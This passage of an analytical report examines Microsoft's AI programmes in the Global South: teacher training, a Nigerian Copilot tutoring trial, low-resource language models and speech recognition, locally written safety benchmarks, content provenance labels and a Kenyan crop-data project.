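Microsoft does not appear to have published a count of the Indian teachers it has trained under the programme since the launch. At the launch, it said that all 75 of Delhi's CM Shri schools, a group of selected state schools, would take part. To train two million teachers by the end of 2030, it has to average about 34,000 a month. Microsoft says its worldwide community of educators has more than 100,000 members, which is about as many teachers as it would have to train in India every three months.

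Microsoft's programme in the Philippines is much smaller and easier to check. In November, the company and the country's education department announced that they would train 2,000 teachers and give them credentials in AI literacy by May 2027, according to Gadgets Magazine's *2,000 FILIPINO TEACHERS WILL EARN AI LITERACY CREDENTIALS FROM MICROSOFT AND DEPED* (2026). They also introduced classroom materials on privacy, critical thinking and healthy boundaries with chatbots.

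### Evidence from classrooms

A trial that gives an AI tool to some students and not others can show whether students learn more, which training totals cannot. One of the best such trials in a poor country happened to use Microsoft's Copilot. In the World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested it as an English tutor in nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024.

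The students, mostly aged 15, came to the school computer lab after lessons for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs at a shared computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a topic from the national curriculum, then walked round the room to keep them on task. The prompt told Copilot to act as a tutor and avoid simply giving answers. The teachers had taken a three-day course and had a handbook, session guides and a group chat for problems. Power cuts and internet failures were common.

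About half the eligible students volunteered, and the researchers assigned 1,328 of them by lottery, 657 to the tutoring and 671 to a comparison group that had only normal lessons. Six weeks later, students who won the lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The gain in English alone was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The lottery winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the tutoring had. This result is the most persuasive because the researchers did not write the exam.

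These effects are large for education, where the median trial in low- and middle-income countries raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the English gain equals a year and a half of ordinary schooling in Nigeria, but this is partly because students there learn so little in a normal year. The estimate implies that they gain only about 0.16 standard deviations a year.

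The trial has three weaknesses that matter for Microsoft's programme.

Only 759 students took the final test, 64 percent of the tutoring group and 50 percent of the comparison group, so the test-takers in the two groups may not have been comparable. De Simone and colleagues checked this by removing the highest or lowest scorers from the tutoring group until both groups had the same share of students left. The effect stayed positive and statistically significant, so missing students probably don't explain all of it.

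Much of the overall effect came from one large school, Idia College. Without it, the effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and is only marginally significant. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample. But a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and does not by itself halve it, so the tutoring may have worked better at Idia than elsewhere.

The comparison group also received no extra lessons, while the tutored students had up to 18 more hours of supervised English, so some of their gain could have come from the time rather than from Copilot. De Simone and colleagues doubt this, because extra teaching usually has little effect in groups this large, which averaged 30 students. They still suggest that a future trial include a group tutored by teachers without AI, which would separate the effect of Copilot from that of the extra time.

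Better-off students and those with higher marks gained more. For many of the poorer students, this was one of their first times using a computer. The researchers also chose schools that already had computer labs, so a school without one would need far more than a free chatbot.

#### Other trials

De Simone and colleagues also review earlier studies. In Ghana, students who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations. In India, an after-school programme with software that adjusted to each child raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations and Hindi scores by 0.23 in four and a half months. The Indian software came before today's chatbots.

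The main warning comes from a trial in Türkiye, where students did better at mathematics while they had access to an AI model, but using it as a crutch could harm their learning in the longer run. A version with prompts designed to protect learning had better results. The Nigerian sessions included similar prompts and had a teacher in the room.

A much larger trial, published in November 2026, supports giving teachers a central role. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Researchers encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes, and the students did better in supervised exams. Some earlier studies had found that students did worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools. University lecturers probably have more time and technical help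 than a schoolteacher in Bihar, so the result may not carry over to Indian schools.

These results are encouraging for Microsoft's decision to begin with teachers, but none of the trials tests what it is doing in India. They measure how AI tools affect students, usually under close supervision, rather than how a short course affects teachers. Research on AI support for teachers includes a pilot in Chile of Profe Gabi, a chatbot that mentors new teachers. *Scaling Teacher Support* (Elacqua, Hermosilla and colleagues, 2025) uses the pilot to examine the conditions under which such tools could widen access to professional development, a question that comes before whether pupils learn more.

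The Nigerian teachers had three days of training, ready-made lessons and monitors checking every session. A teacher who takes a four- or five-hour online course and then returns to a class of 50 with no computers is unlikely to produce the same gains.

Microsoft could afford to copy the Nigerian programme more closely. The pilot cost about $48 per student, and once it was running, each additional student cost $9. At $48 each, six weeks of tutoring for all eight million Indian students would cost about $384 million, less than a fifth of what Microsoft says it spends in one year on schools, nonprofits and training in the Global South. Costs in India would differ, and schools without computers would need them first.

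### Free tools and future customers

Students who use cheap Microsoft software at school can become customers later, and so can governments that receive free training. A ministry whose teachers all hold Microsoft credentials has a reason to keep buying from Microsoft. Elevate's structure adds to the suspicion that the programme is meant to win customers, since the same unit handles both donations and sales.

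The courses give some support to this concern. Crouse found that Career Essentials in Generative AI favours Copilot over Google's Gemini and that some of the related training focuses on Azure. Microsoft recommends a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence for two courses on its credential list. Applied Skills, the credential that comes closest to proving ability, tests skill with Microsoft technology. Google has similar reasons to train teachers in Maharashtra for free.

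Some critics are concerned about more than market share. A review of AI in schools by EdTech Hub, which researches technology in education in poorer countries, includes a recommendation to help teachers "resist AI neocolonialism". A teacher who knows only one company's tools would find it hard to judge when those tools don't suit her pupils.

Supporters of the programme could reply that schools get tools they could not otherwise afford. In Benin City, students used the free version of Copilot, and De Simone and colleagues point out that older tutoring software often has a per-student fee. If those students now prefer Copilot to Gemini, the improvement in their English far outweighs that drawback. Much of what they learned, such as how to question an answer and ask for an explanation, would also work with any other chatbot.

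This reply is convincing as long as the tools stay free and schools can stop using them, but neither is certain. Crouse reported that the LinkedIn course would be free "through 2025". When Microsoft (2026) announced new AI features for schools in January, it offered them "at no additional cost", but schools may still have to pay for the product that includes them. A school that has built its lessons around a free service has little bargaining power if the price changes.

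The training need not favour one supplier. Four of the five modules in *Introduction to AI literacy* cover general subjects, such as what AI can and cannot do, and only one presents Microsoft's free tools. Governments can also train teachers through a public institution. The state of Assam plans to train 20,000 teachers with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to The Sentinel's *Assam to Train 20,000 Teachers in AI Literacy with IIT Madras Partnership* (2026). That is one percent of Microsoft's target for India, so most states will probably keep accepting help from companies. They could still ask for courses that teachers can complete with any chatbot, and a final test that a public exam board sets and marks.

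## Making AI work in more languages

A teacher in Malawi can finish an AI course and still have a chatbot that writes poor Chichewa, the language most people around her speak. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, puts the share of Malawians who speak English at under 4 percent. In the language part of its programme, Microsoft helps pay for language data, adapts existing AI models, builds speech recognition and supports tests that people write in their own languages.

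### Why AI does worse in some languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or recorded speech for training AI, however many people speak it. Saraiki has millions of speakers in Pakistan but a tiny presence on the web. Icelandic has a strong web presence even though fewer than half a million people speak it.

Language models learn by predicting text, so they need a lot of it. More than 7,000 languages exist, but 20 account for about 90 percent of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use heavily. Zamir and colleagues counted the words in FineWeb2, a cleaned-up collection drawn from that archive, and sorted languages into four tiers.

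| Tier | Words of web text | How to make AI work in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Translate into English and back |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Train an existing model further on the language |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Adapt an existing model lightly |
| High | Over 100 billion | Use existing models, which already work well |

Five million words is about 50 long novels. A model that learns a language from so little writes nonsense in it.

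The way models read text adds to the problem. Software first splits each sentence into pieces called tokens, which developers choose according to how often they occur in the training text, which is mostly English. Common English words such as "love" therefore stay whole, but the software may cut the Chichewa word *ndimakukonda* ("I love you") into fragments that don't match its meaningful parts. AI companies usually charge by the token, and models write one token at a time, so if a Chichewa answer needs twice as many tokens as the English one, it costs twice as much and takes twice as long.

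Developers also have few ways to find out how badly a model is doing. When Zamir and colleagues looked for multilingual tests, they found Chichewa and Māori in only two, one of translation and one of reading comprehension. The usual remedy is to translate an English test. This is useful for checking whether a model can answer an English exam in Chichewa, but Malawians may want to ask about different things.

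### Inuktitut by way of English

Developers can make AI available in a new language by adding a translator that turns the user's question into English and the model's English answer back into the user's language. This gives speakers of a small language access to the best models, but the model receives only the translation, with any errors or omissions the translator introduced. Developers can instead train the model in the language itself, which needs far more text.

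The Lab tried translation for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and further training for Chichewa and for Māori, a language of New Zealand. Smith and Crampton mention all three in their post about the Global South, although Inuktitut and Māori are spoken in rich countries.

Zamir and colleagues trained a translator between Inuktitut and English on the records of Nunavut's legislature, news articles and children's books. They measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. It scored 32.8 when translating into English, compared with 29.2 for Microsoft's commercial Azure Translator, and 16.3 when translating into Inuktitut, compared with Azure's 11.9.

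The researchers then gave several OpenAI models a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell by more than half when the questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Running the questions through the new translator first raised accuracy by 11.5 to 14.6 percent, depending on the model.

The exam tested only translation from Inuktitut, the easier direction, because the models answered by choosing an option. A conversation would also require translating replies into Inuktitut. The lower score for translating into Inuktitut somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two directions, because Inuktitut words are very long and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as a mistake.

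Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, had written two months earlier that "there is no workaround" for missing training data. The Inuktitut system is a partial workaround, though the Lab still needed help from the government of Nunavut to collect new Inuktitut and English text.

### Training a model in Chichewa

Chichewa has enough text for the other method. Zamir and colleagues went through four steps:

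1. They translated 1,250 English sentences on 25 subjects into Chichewa and back, and measured how much of the meaning survived. Gemma 3, which Google lets anyone download and modify, did best of three AI models. Azure Translator did best of five translation systems, slightly ahead of Google Translate.
2. They gathered Chichewa web pages and had a large AI model rewrite them to correct errors and remove harmful material. They also translated English educational pages into Chichewa. The final mixture was one third real Chichewa, one third translated Chichewa and one third English, about 433 million tokens in all.
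3. They trained Gemma 3 further on this mixture, and then on questions and answers, many of them also translated.
4. They merged the resulting Chichewa specialist with Google's general assistant.

The merging step is less mysterious than it sounds. A model is a list of billions of numbers, and all the versions of Gemma 3 here started from the same list, the base model. For each number, Zamir and colleagues calculated:

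merged = base + 0.4 × (assistant − base) + 0.6 × (specialist − base)

The merged model keeps 40 percent of the change that turned the base model into a helpful assistant and 60 percent of the change that the Chichewa training made. If one number is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the assistant and 0.40 in the specialist, it becomes 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.48 in the merged model. A larger share for the specialist improves the Chichewa a little at first but makes the English worse.

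Without merging, the specialist lost much of what the assistant had learned, including other languages and some of its safety training. On ToxiGen, an English test about hateful language, the smaller assistant scored 81, the specialist 42 and the merged model 78.

#### What the training gained

The table gives scores out of 100, before and after the training, for two models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

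| Test and model size | Chichewa before | Chichewa after | Māori before | Māori after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests, 4 billion | 36.9 | 50.9 | 37.0 | 48.4 |
| Average of all tests, 12 billion | 44.5 | 55.5 | 42.8 | 52.3 |
| Professionally translated exam, 4 billion | 45.4 | 53.6 | 35.1 | 47.6 |
| Professionally translated exam, 12 billion | 55.0 | 66.2 | 43.5 | 52.5 |

Most of the improvement seems to be real, because the models gained 8 to 13 points on the exam that professional translators prepared. The averages alone would not be very convincing. Machine translation produced ten of the tests and much of the training text, so the models could have gained points by getting used to machine-made Chichewa.

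In Chichewa, the 4-billion-parameter model does slightly better than the ordinary 27-billion Gemma 3 assistant. A model that small can run on a good laptop, so a college in Lilongwe could use it without renting data-centre capacity. The 12-billion model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in a comparison judged by another AI model, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best commercial models have improved a great deal since.

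The lack of safety testing in Chichewa is a bigger gap in the evidence. ToxiGen and the other safety tests were all in English, and Zamir and colleagues concede that merging is unlikely to guarantee safe behaviour in other languages. A model could refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Chichewa.

They also measured how much each kind of training text helped. Before the extra training, the 4-billion base model averaged 40.0 in Chichewa. Training on raw Chichewa web pages alone raised the average to 48.8, and adding all the rewritten, English and translated text raised it only three more points, to 51.8. Text that people had written in Chichewa produced about three quarters of the gain. Some of that advantage may come from being added first, since early improvements are usually easier, but the result is still a good argument for paying people to write more.

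### LINGUA Africa

LINGUA Africa, a $5.5 million open call announced by Smith and Crampton, funds this kind of work. It is led by the Masakhane African Languages Hub (a funder of African language technology), the AI for Good Lab and the Gates Foundation, with extra support from the UK government. It follows an earlier scheme for neglected European languages.

When applications opened in May, the description had changed. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a partner, but does not mention the UK or give a total. The headline of Aimuengheuwa's *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative* (2026) puts the sum at a little over $1 million. Both figures could be right if the smaller one is cash and the larger one includes free computing, but the partners do not appear to have published a breakdown. The British money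 may have gone to the Hub more generally. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) lists the UK's foreign office among the backers of a separate call for datasets in 50 African languages.

The call offered three sizes of grant, with the limits as guidance rather than strict ceilings.

| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 |
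| Building models or tools | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Putting language technology to use, for example in health or farming | Up to $250,000 | Up to $400,000 |

The credits pay for time on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so they are worth a lot to a university that needs to train a model but very little to a team that mainly has to pay people to record speech. The largest grants also go to applications, although most African languages lack data. The funders reasonably want projects that help someone soon, but a team building an application in a language with hardly any data has to collect some first.

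The Hub chose 26 of more than 800 applicants from 64 countries, or about 3 percent. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the Hub announced them in Lagos at Deep Learning Indaba, an African AI conference. If the whole $5.5 million went to these 26, each would receive an average of about $212,000. According to Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*, some get both cash and computing, while others get only computing.

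Arusha Technical College in Tanzania will build the country's first substantial dataset of Tanzanian Sign Language. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, wants models to recognise four dialects of Hausa instead of treating them as one standard form. The World Health Organization, Uganda's Infectious Diseases Institute and Ushahidi, a Kenyan technology nonprofit, will apply language technology to public health and emergencies.

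#### Who owns the data

Every winner has to contribute resources under an open licence. Microsoft's call does not specify who will own the resources or which licence to use. Normally the creator of a dataset keeps the copyright, and an open licence lets everyone else use the data. If HausaNLP released its data on those terms, a student in Kano, Microsoft and Google could all train models on it for free.

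Some communities object to this. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has refused to release its recordings openly and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori. It worries that a foreign company could take a community's speech, build a product from it and sell that product back to the community.

A restrictive licence also has drawbacks. Zamir and colleagues trained the Chichewa model on text from openly available collections, and few researchers in Malawi could afford to negotiate for each one. If no open recordings exist, large companies can pay for private ones, but a small African firm usually can't. An open licence is therefore probably the better default for publicly funded data. But it gives the speakers no share of any profit, and the funders could have let communities choose a licence that charges only large companies.

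### Speech recognition in Kenya

Many people who speak low-resource languages seldom write them, so a chatbot that only reads text is of limited use to them. In Project Gecko, Microsoft Research's work on AI tools for farmers, speech systems failed to recognise local languages and accents. Microsoft Research's Nairobi laboratory then built the Paza models, named after the Swahili phrase *paza sauti* ("raise your voice"), which turn speech into text in Swahili, Dholuo, Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali.

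Microsoft Research's *Paza* describes how the laboratory took three existing models, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's MMS and OpenAI's Whisper, and trained them further on recordings in the six languages. The team gave farmers phones with early Kikuyu and Swahili versions. The farmers pointed out which mistakes caused the most trouble, and the team used their comments in the next round of training.

#### Counting the mistakes

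Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words the system got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the person said. The character error rate does the same for individual characters.

Suppose a farmer says *mahindi yangu yana wadudu*, "my maize has insects", and the system writes *mahindi yangu yana dudu*. One word in four is wrong, so the word error rate is 25 percent. Only two of the 25 characters (counting spaces) are missing, so the character error rate is 8 percent. The character error rate is fairer to languages that build long words from many parts, but it can make a transcript seem more accurate than it is. The word error rate can exceed 100 percent if the system adds enough words that nobody said.

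*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (Muchai, Chege and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same three models trained on the same six languages. It comes from the same team and gives the clearest figures, though the released Paza models may differ in detail. The table gives character error rates after training on 450 hours of speech per language.

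| Language | Phi-4 after training | MMS after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dholuo | 17 percent | 18 percent |
| Kikuyu | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| Somali | 24 percent | 36 percent |
| Swahili | 26 percent | 25 percent |
| Kalenjin | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| Maasai | 48 percent | 36 percent |

Whisper did much worse, at about 70 percent in Kikuyu and Kalenjin after 200 hours, partly because it tends to repeat itself in a loop. Microsoft Research added a step to the released version to deal with this.

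Even the best of these results would leave mistakes in roughly half the words. That may be good enough for a farmer searching for a video about maize pests, because a language model can often interpret *dudu* as *wadudu*, but not for writing down a pesticide dose. The results are worst for Maasai, with over a third of characters wrong in both models.

More recordings of the same kind would help only up to a point. MMS hardly improved after 150 hours, while Phi-4 kept improving in most languages until about 300. Recordings on the right subject made more difference. When Muchai and colleagues added 38 hours of Kikuyu speech about farming to 200 hours of general speech, Phi-4's errors on similar farming recordings fell by up to 83 percent. MMS also improved on those recordings, but its character error rate on farming speech from another source rose from 32 to 56 percent, which tests on similar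 recordings alone would not have shown.

Microsoft's product page *Paza* now advertises the 83 percent figure, along with the finding that performance "saturates" at 150 to 300 hours. The study presents these results more cautiously. It ran each experiment once, tested the farming recordings in one language, and did not separate the effect of the subject matter from the effect of having more data.

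#### PazaBench

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares 52 speech recognition models across 39 African languages. The benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing AI systems, contains almost 200,000 recordings from six public collections. The table gives the median error rates of four of the models and their speeds on a powerful data centre chip.

| Model | Character errors | Word errors | Speed compared with real time |
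|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Omnilingual ASR, largest version | 9 percent | 34 percent | 7.5 times |
| Meta's Omnilingual ASR, smallest fast version | 16 percent | 54 percent | 639 times |
| Paza, based on Phi-4 | 46 percent | 96 percent | 40 times |
| Phi-4 before the Paza training | 85 percent | 123 percent | 27 times |

Meta's models score far higher than Microsoft's on Microsoft's own benchmark. The comparison is unfair to Paza because Microsoft trained it for six languages and the benchmark covers 39, while Meta trained Omnilingual for more than 1,600. Microsoft says Paza beats earlier systems in those six. But Meta's models are the better starting point for a developer who needs one model for Hausa, Zulu and Wolof.

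Speed matters too, because slow models cost more to run. Meta's fast version can transcribe an hour of speech in under six seconds, while the most accurate one takes eight minutes. A health hotline with thousands of callers might accept more mistakes in exchange for faster, cheaper transcription.

The leading scores may somewhat overstate how well the models perform. The test recordings are public, and Muchai and colleagues warn that some of the models may have trained on them. They also did not test background noise separately, and a farmer is more likely to be standing beside a road or a generator than in a quiet room.

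Smith and Crampton wrongly call PazaBench the first leaderboard for speech recognition. Microsoft Research claims only that it is the first for low-resource languages, but even this is doubtful, because Muchai and colleagues themselves cite SimbaBench, a 2025 leaderboard that includes speech recognition and draws on data from 61 African languages. PazaBench does more than SimbaBench to compare speed and types of model. Microsoft Research now advertises 61 languages on the live *PazaBench Leaderboard* website. The November paper has 39 languages and 61 test sets, so the website's figure may be the number of test sets.

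Other developers are working on the same languages. Mark Gatere of C-elo Labs adapted an Nvidia model to Dholuo and Kikuyu. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) reports word error rates of 34 and 43 percent. These are lower than Paza's, but the two sets of results can't be compared because Gatere used different recordings. Testing both systems on a shared benchmark such as PazaBench would allow a direct comparison.

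### A question that translation spoils

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) wrote sample questions for a project that tests health chatbots in India. One was "I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri?" Shivratri is a Hindu festival at which many people fast for a day and a night.

Suppose a woman asks this in Hindi and uses the word *vrat*. A *vrat* is a religious fast. Some people eat fruit and drink milk during it, while others keep a *nirjala vrat* and do not even drink water. A translator would probably write "fast". An English-centred model might then give her dieting advice, such as to drink plenty of water and stop if she feels dizzy.

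She may be unable to follow that advice without breaking her vow. If she goes without water, her blood pressure could fall further and she could faint. A good answer would include questions about which kind of fast she means and whether she takes any medicine, and possibly a suggestion to keep the version with fruit and milk.

A translated test would also miss the problem. If the question and marking guide were written in English, the answer "drink plenty of water" would earn full marks in every language. Someone who has kept the fast would notice the mistake immediately, so it matters who writes the test.

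#### AILuminate

Microsoft is applying this idea to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities. AILuminate tests an AI system with prompts that could draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm, and measures how often the system responds unsafely.

Microsoft is helping to lead an extension with academic and government institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore. It begins with a pilot set of 7,000 prompts in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Smith and Crampton say the partners are building it "from the ground up" because machine translation fails when local expressions change their meaning.

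The prompts combine text with images, which makes local knowledge even more important. The words "our new neighbours" and a photograph of rats are each harmless alone, but together they can insult a particular group, and a person from the area is much more likely to know which group.

The choice of languages is less suited to a programme for the Global South. The pilot includes Japanese and Korean, which are spoken in rich countries, but no African language. A model that gives safe answers in Hindi could still give dangerous ones in Hausa.

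#### Samiksha

Samiksha, from a Sanskrit word for a thorough review, goes further in letting users decide what to test. Microsoft Research India developed it with Karya, a company that pays people in rural and poor communities for data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that involves the public in decisions about AI. The nonprofit's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* warns that countries adopting AI on a large scale may have no way to evaluate it themselves.

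The pilot took place between June and August 2025 and tested health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Hamna and colleagues describe how a concern in the community became a scored answer:

1. The researchers interviewed five Indian civil society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what a good answer looks like.
2. They grouped the replies into eight health themes, such as maternal health and caring for older relatives, plus one for everything else.
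3. Karya recruited 15 people, five for each language. Each wrote about 50 questions of the kind they would put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and adapted about 50 more from real chatbot records.
4. Three AI models answered the questions.
5. The workers and an AI judge scored the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and conciseness, using marking guides that the researchers had prepared with the organisations.

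Karya paid workers 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation. The workers wrote 810 new questions, some of which touched on money, stigma or gender norms. The researchers had written sample questions for each theme to guide them. In one, a patient wants to change gynaecologists without awkwardness because hers "tells my mother everything". In another, a patient has to add iron to a diet without meat, so a chatbot's recommendation of liver would be medically correct but useless.

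The workers were well placed to notice this, but less able to judge accuracy. They knew something about healthcare but were not doctors, and a fluent answer with the wrong dose could easily have fooled them. They were also aged between 19 and 36, and 14 of the 15 had been to university. The questions they wrote about a grandmother's medicines might differ in content and wording from those of a grandmother who never went to school. Hamna and colleagues say they are recruiting a broader range of people as the project grows.

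The project has grown quickly, and Microsoft now describes a first full version with more than 20,000 items in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations. Karya describes the items as real-world questions in several fields, not only health. The method is slower and more expensive than machine translation, but it costs very little compared with the $50 billion programme. At the pilot's rates, workers would receive 2.2 million rupees, or roughly $25,000, for 20,000 questions and 100,000 evaluations.

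### Labels for AI-made pictures and video

Microsoft also wants people to be able to check, in their own language, where a picture or video came from. The company belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a technical standard for labelling digital files.

The label is a record inside the file that can state which camera or AI tool made the picture and list any later edits. The tool signs this record with a cryptographic key. If anyone alters the picture or the record without signing again, software can detect the mismatch. An app can display a symbol that users tap to read the history.

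The standard is currently designed mainly for English, and an English notice about "provenance" would puzzle many people who speak English quite well. Smith and Crampton promise support for several Indic languages in the metadata (the record itself), the specifications and the advice to app designers, as well as help with using the labels on phones. A woman in Chennai who receives a video of a politician could then read in Tamil that an AI tool generated it.

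Smith and Crampton expect this to help hundreds of millions more Indians identify AI-made media. That is optimistic, because a label must be added and preserved before its language matters. The tool that made the video has to add the label, and someone who wants to deceive people will choose a tool that doesn't. Messaging apps often remove labels when they compress a file, and a screenshot doesn't keep them. Users need to learn in their own languages, including Tamil, that a missing label doesn't prove a video is real, or they may trust an unlabelled fake more than they did before.

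### Does better language ability raise use?

In making the case for this work, Microsoft assumes that more people will use AI if it works better in their language. In the Lab's study of language and AI use, Misra and colleagues grouped countries by dominant language. In 2025, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI in countries where that language was low-resource, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere.

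Those countries also tend to be poorer and less connected. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues attributed 2.1 percentage points of the difference to language. That is less than a fifth of the original 11.4-point gap. Their summary gives the figure as about 20 percent, which is relative to the low-resource countries' own level of use. By Microsoft's own estimate, then, income, internet access and the other factors account for much more of the gap than language does.

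The estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Misra and colleagues calculated the effect in four ways, and in two of them the range includes zero. They did not adjust for education, and lower education levels could separately reduce AI use in the same countries.

Sorting whole countries by language is difficult too. Misra and colleagues put Benin in the high-resource group and Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource group, although French is the official language of both. They also count Angola and Chad as high-resource, but many people there are more comfortable in a local language than in Portuguese or French. Such errors would probably make the measured effect of language too small, and Misra and colleagues found similar or larger effects when they changed the sorting rules.

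#### Japan and South Korea

Microsoft's report on early 2026 gives more recent evidence. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43 percent in South Korea and by 34 percent in Japan. AI models had become much better in Korean and Japanese. On a standard exam in Japanese, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50 percent and its later GPT-4o about 80 percent, and the gap between Japanese and English scores shrank from 20 points to 9. On a harder exam, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was better at Korean.

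One heading in the report reads that AI's better Japanese "is helping drive AI diffusion in Japan". The text beneath it is more cautious, describing the growth as "consistent with" better models, a wider choice of AI products and new national policies.

The cautious version is right because several things changed at once. GPT-5 was better at Korean, but it was also better at mathematics, programming and most other tasks. Microsoft's chart of Japanese AI use marks the release of a popular image generator, which people may have tried for reasons unrelated to language ability. The timing is also a problem, because Japanese scores made their biggest jump by August 2024, well before the growth that Microsoft wants to explain. People may have taken a while to notice the improvement, but the same argument could link almost any improvement to any later growth.

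If language were the main cause, use should have grown much less where AI had not improved in the local language. Microsoft does not make this comparison, and its list of the fastest-growing economies gives some reason for doubt. Use rose by 32 percent in Mongolia, 31 percent in Laos and 25 percent in Cambodia, but the report's main multilingual test does not include Mongolian, Lao or Khmer, so it offers no evidence that better language ability caused the growth there. Use also rose by 26 percent in El Salvador, where people speak Spanish, which AI already handled well. Language may still have had an effect, since models may have improved in Khmer too, but these cases show that use can grow quickly for other reasons.

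Even if better Japanese did cause the growth in Japan, that would be weak evidence about Malawi. Japan has about 120 million people, most of them online and many able to pay for a subscription. AI companies have a strong incentive to make their products work well in Japanese, and plenty of text to do it with. Korean has less text but a similarly attractive market. Chichewa has millions of speakers, but few of them could pay for AI, so companies will probably improve their Chichewa last unless someone else covers the cost.

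A Japanese office worker already has electricity, a fast connection and a good phone, so AI's poor Japanese may have been the main thing stopping her from using it. Most Malawians are offline, and a better Chichewa model won't help them until they have a phone and can afford data. For Malawians already online, a better model could matter more than it did in Japan, because so few of them can use English instead.

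The Lab could test whether better language support increases AI use by offering its Chichewa model to half of a group of Malawian schools or farmers' cooperatives with internet access, chosen by lottery, and the ordinary Gemma 3 to the rest. If the groups with the better Chichewa model were using AI more often six months later, Microsoft would have evidence of an effect that the examples of Japan and South Korea cannot establish.

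## Local projects in farming and food security

The fourth part of Microsoft's programme applies AI to local problems. Even an AI system that understands Kikuyu helps a farmer only if its advice suits her crops, her soil and the shops she can reach. Smith and Crampton describe three farming projects: a crop data system in Kenya, a map of water-saving rice farming in the Indian state of Punjab, and Project Gecko, which builds assistants for farmers in East Africa and South Asia.

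Smith and Crampton write that Microsoft's investments prioritise "locally defined problems", but they don't explain what makes a problem locally defined. A ministry in Nairobi, a grain trader and a woman with two acres of maize might each describe Kenya's food problem differently. A research laboratory could also consult all of them only after choosing its tool. Four yes-or-no questions about each project make the promise easier to check.

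| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | People in the country asked for help with it, or could have redirected the project | Microsoft or its research partners chose it and consulted people later |
| Who holds the data? | A local institution or the farmers themselves decide who may use it | Local users depend on Microsoft for access |
| Who can change the tool? | Somebody local has the code, the right to alter it and the skills to do so | Only Microsoft can repair or adapt it |
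| Who pays when the pilot ends? | A named organisation has set aside money for upkeep | The money stops with the grant |

### Kenya's crop data

The Kenyan project is ADAPT-Kenya, short for AI-enabled Data for Agriculture Products & Transformation for Kenya. NASA Harvest's *Building Scalable Food Security Solutions with Satellite Data and AI* describes it as an open national farm data system that the partners hope to extend to other countries in the region. NASA Harvest is an international consortium commissioned by NASA and led by the University of Maryland.

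A government that knows a poor maize harvest is coming can arrange imports before prices jump, but Kenya often lacks that knowledge. Philip Thigo, the country's technology envoy, said fragmented and inconsistent data were holding back decisions about food security, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's agritech push*.

#### From an image to a warning

The partners have announced what they want to produce, including field boundaries, crop maps and yield forecasts, but not their detailed method. Systems of this kind usually work as follows:

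1. Software finds the edges of fields in satellite images and separates cropland from forest, pasture and towns.
2. A model identifies the crop in each field. Maize and tea, for example, change colour on different schedules, so the model compares a season of images with fields where somebody has recorded the crop on the ground.
3. The system tracks the health of the crop. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so analysts calculate (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red). A field that reflects 45 percent of near-infrared light and 5 percent of red light scores 0.8. If drought changes those figures to 30 and 10 percent, the score falls to 0.5.
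4. A second model estimates the yield per hectare from these scores, the weather and the harvests of earlier years.
5. Multiplying the yield by the planted area gives the expected harvest.

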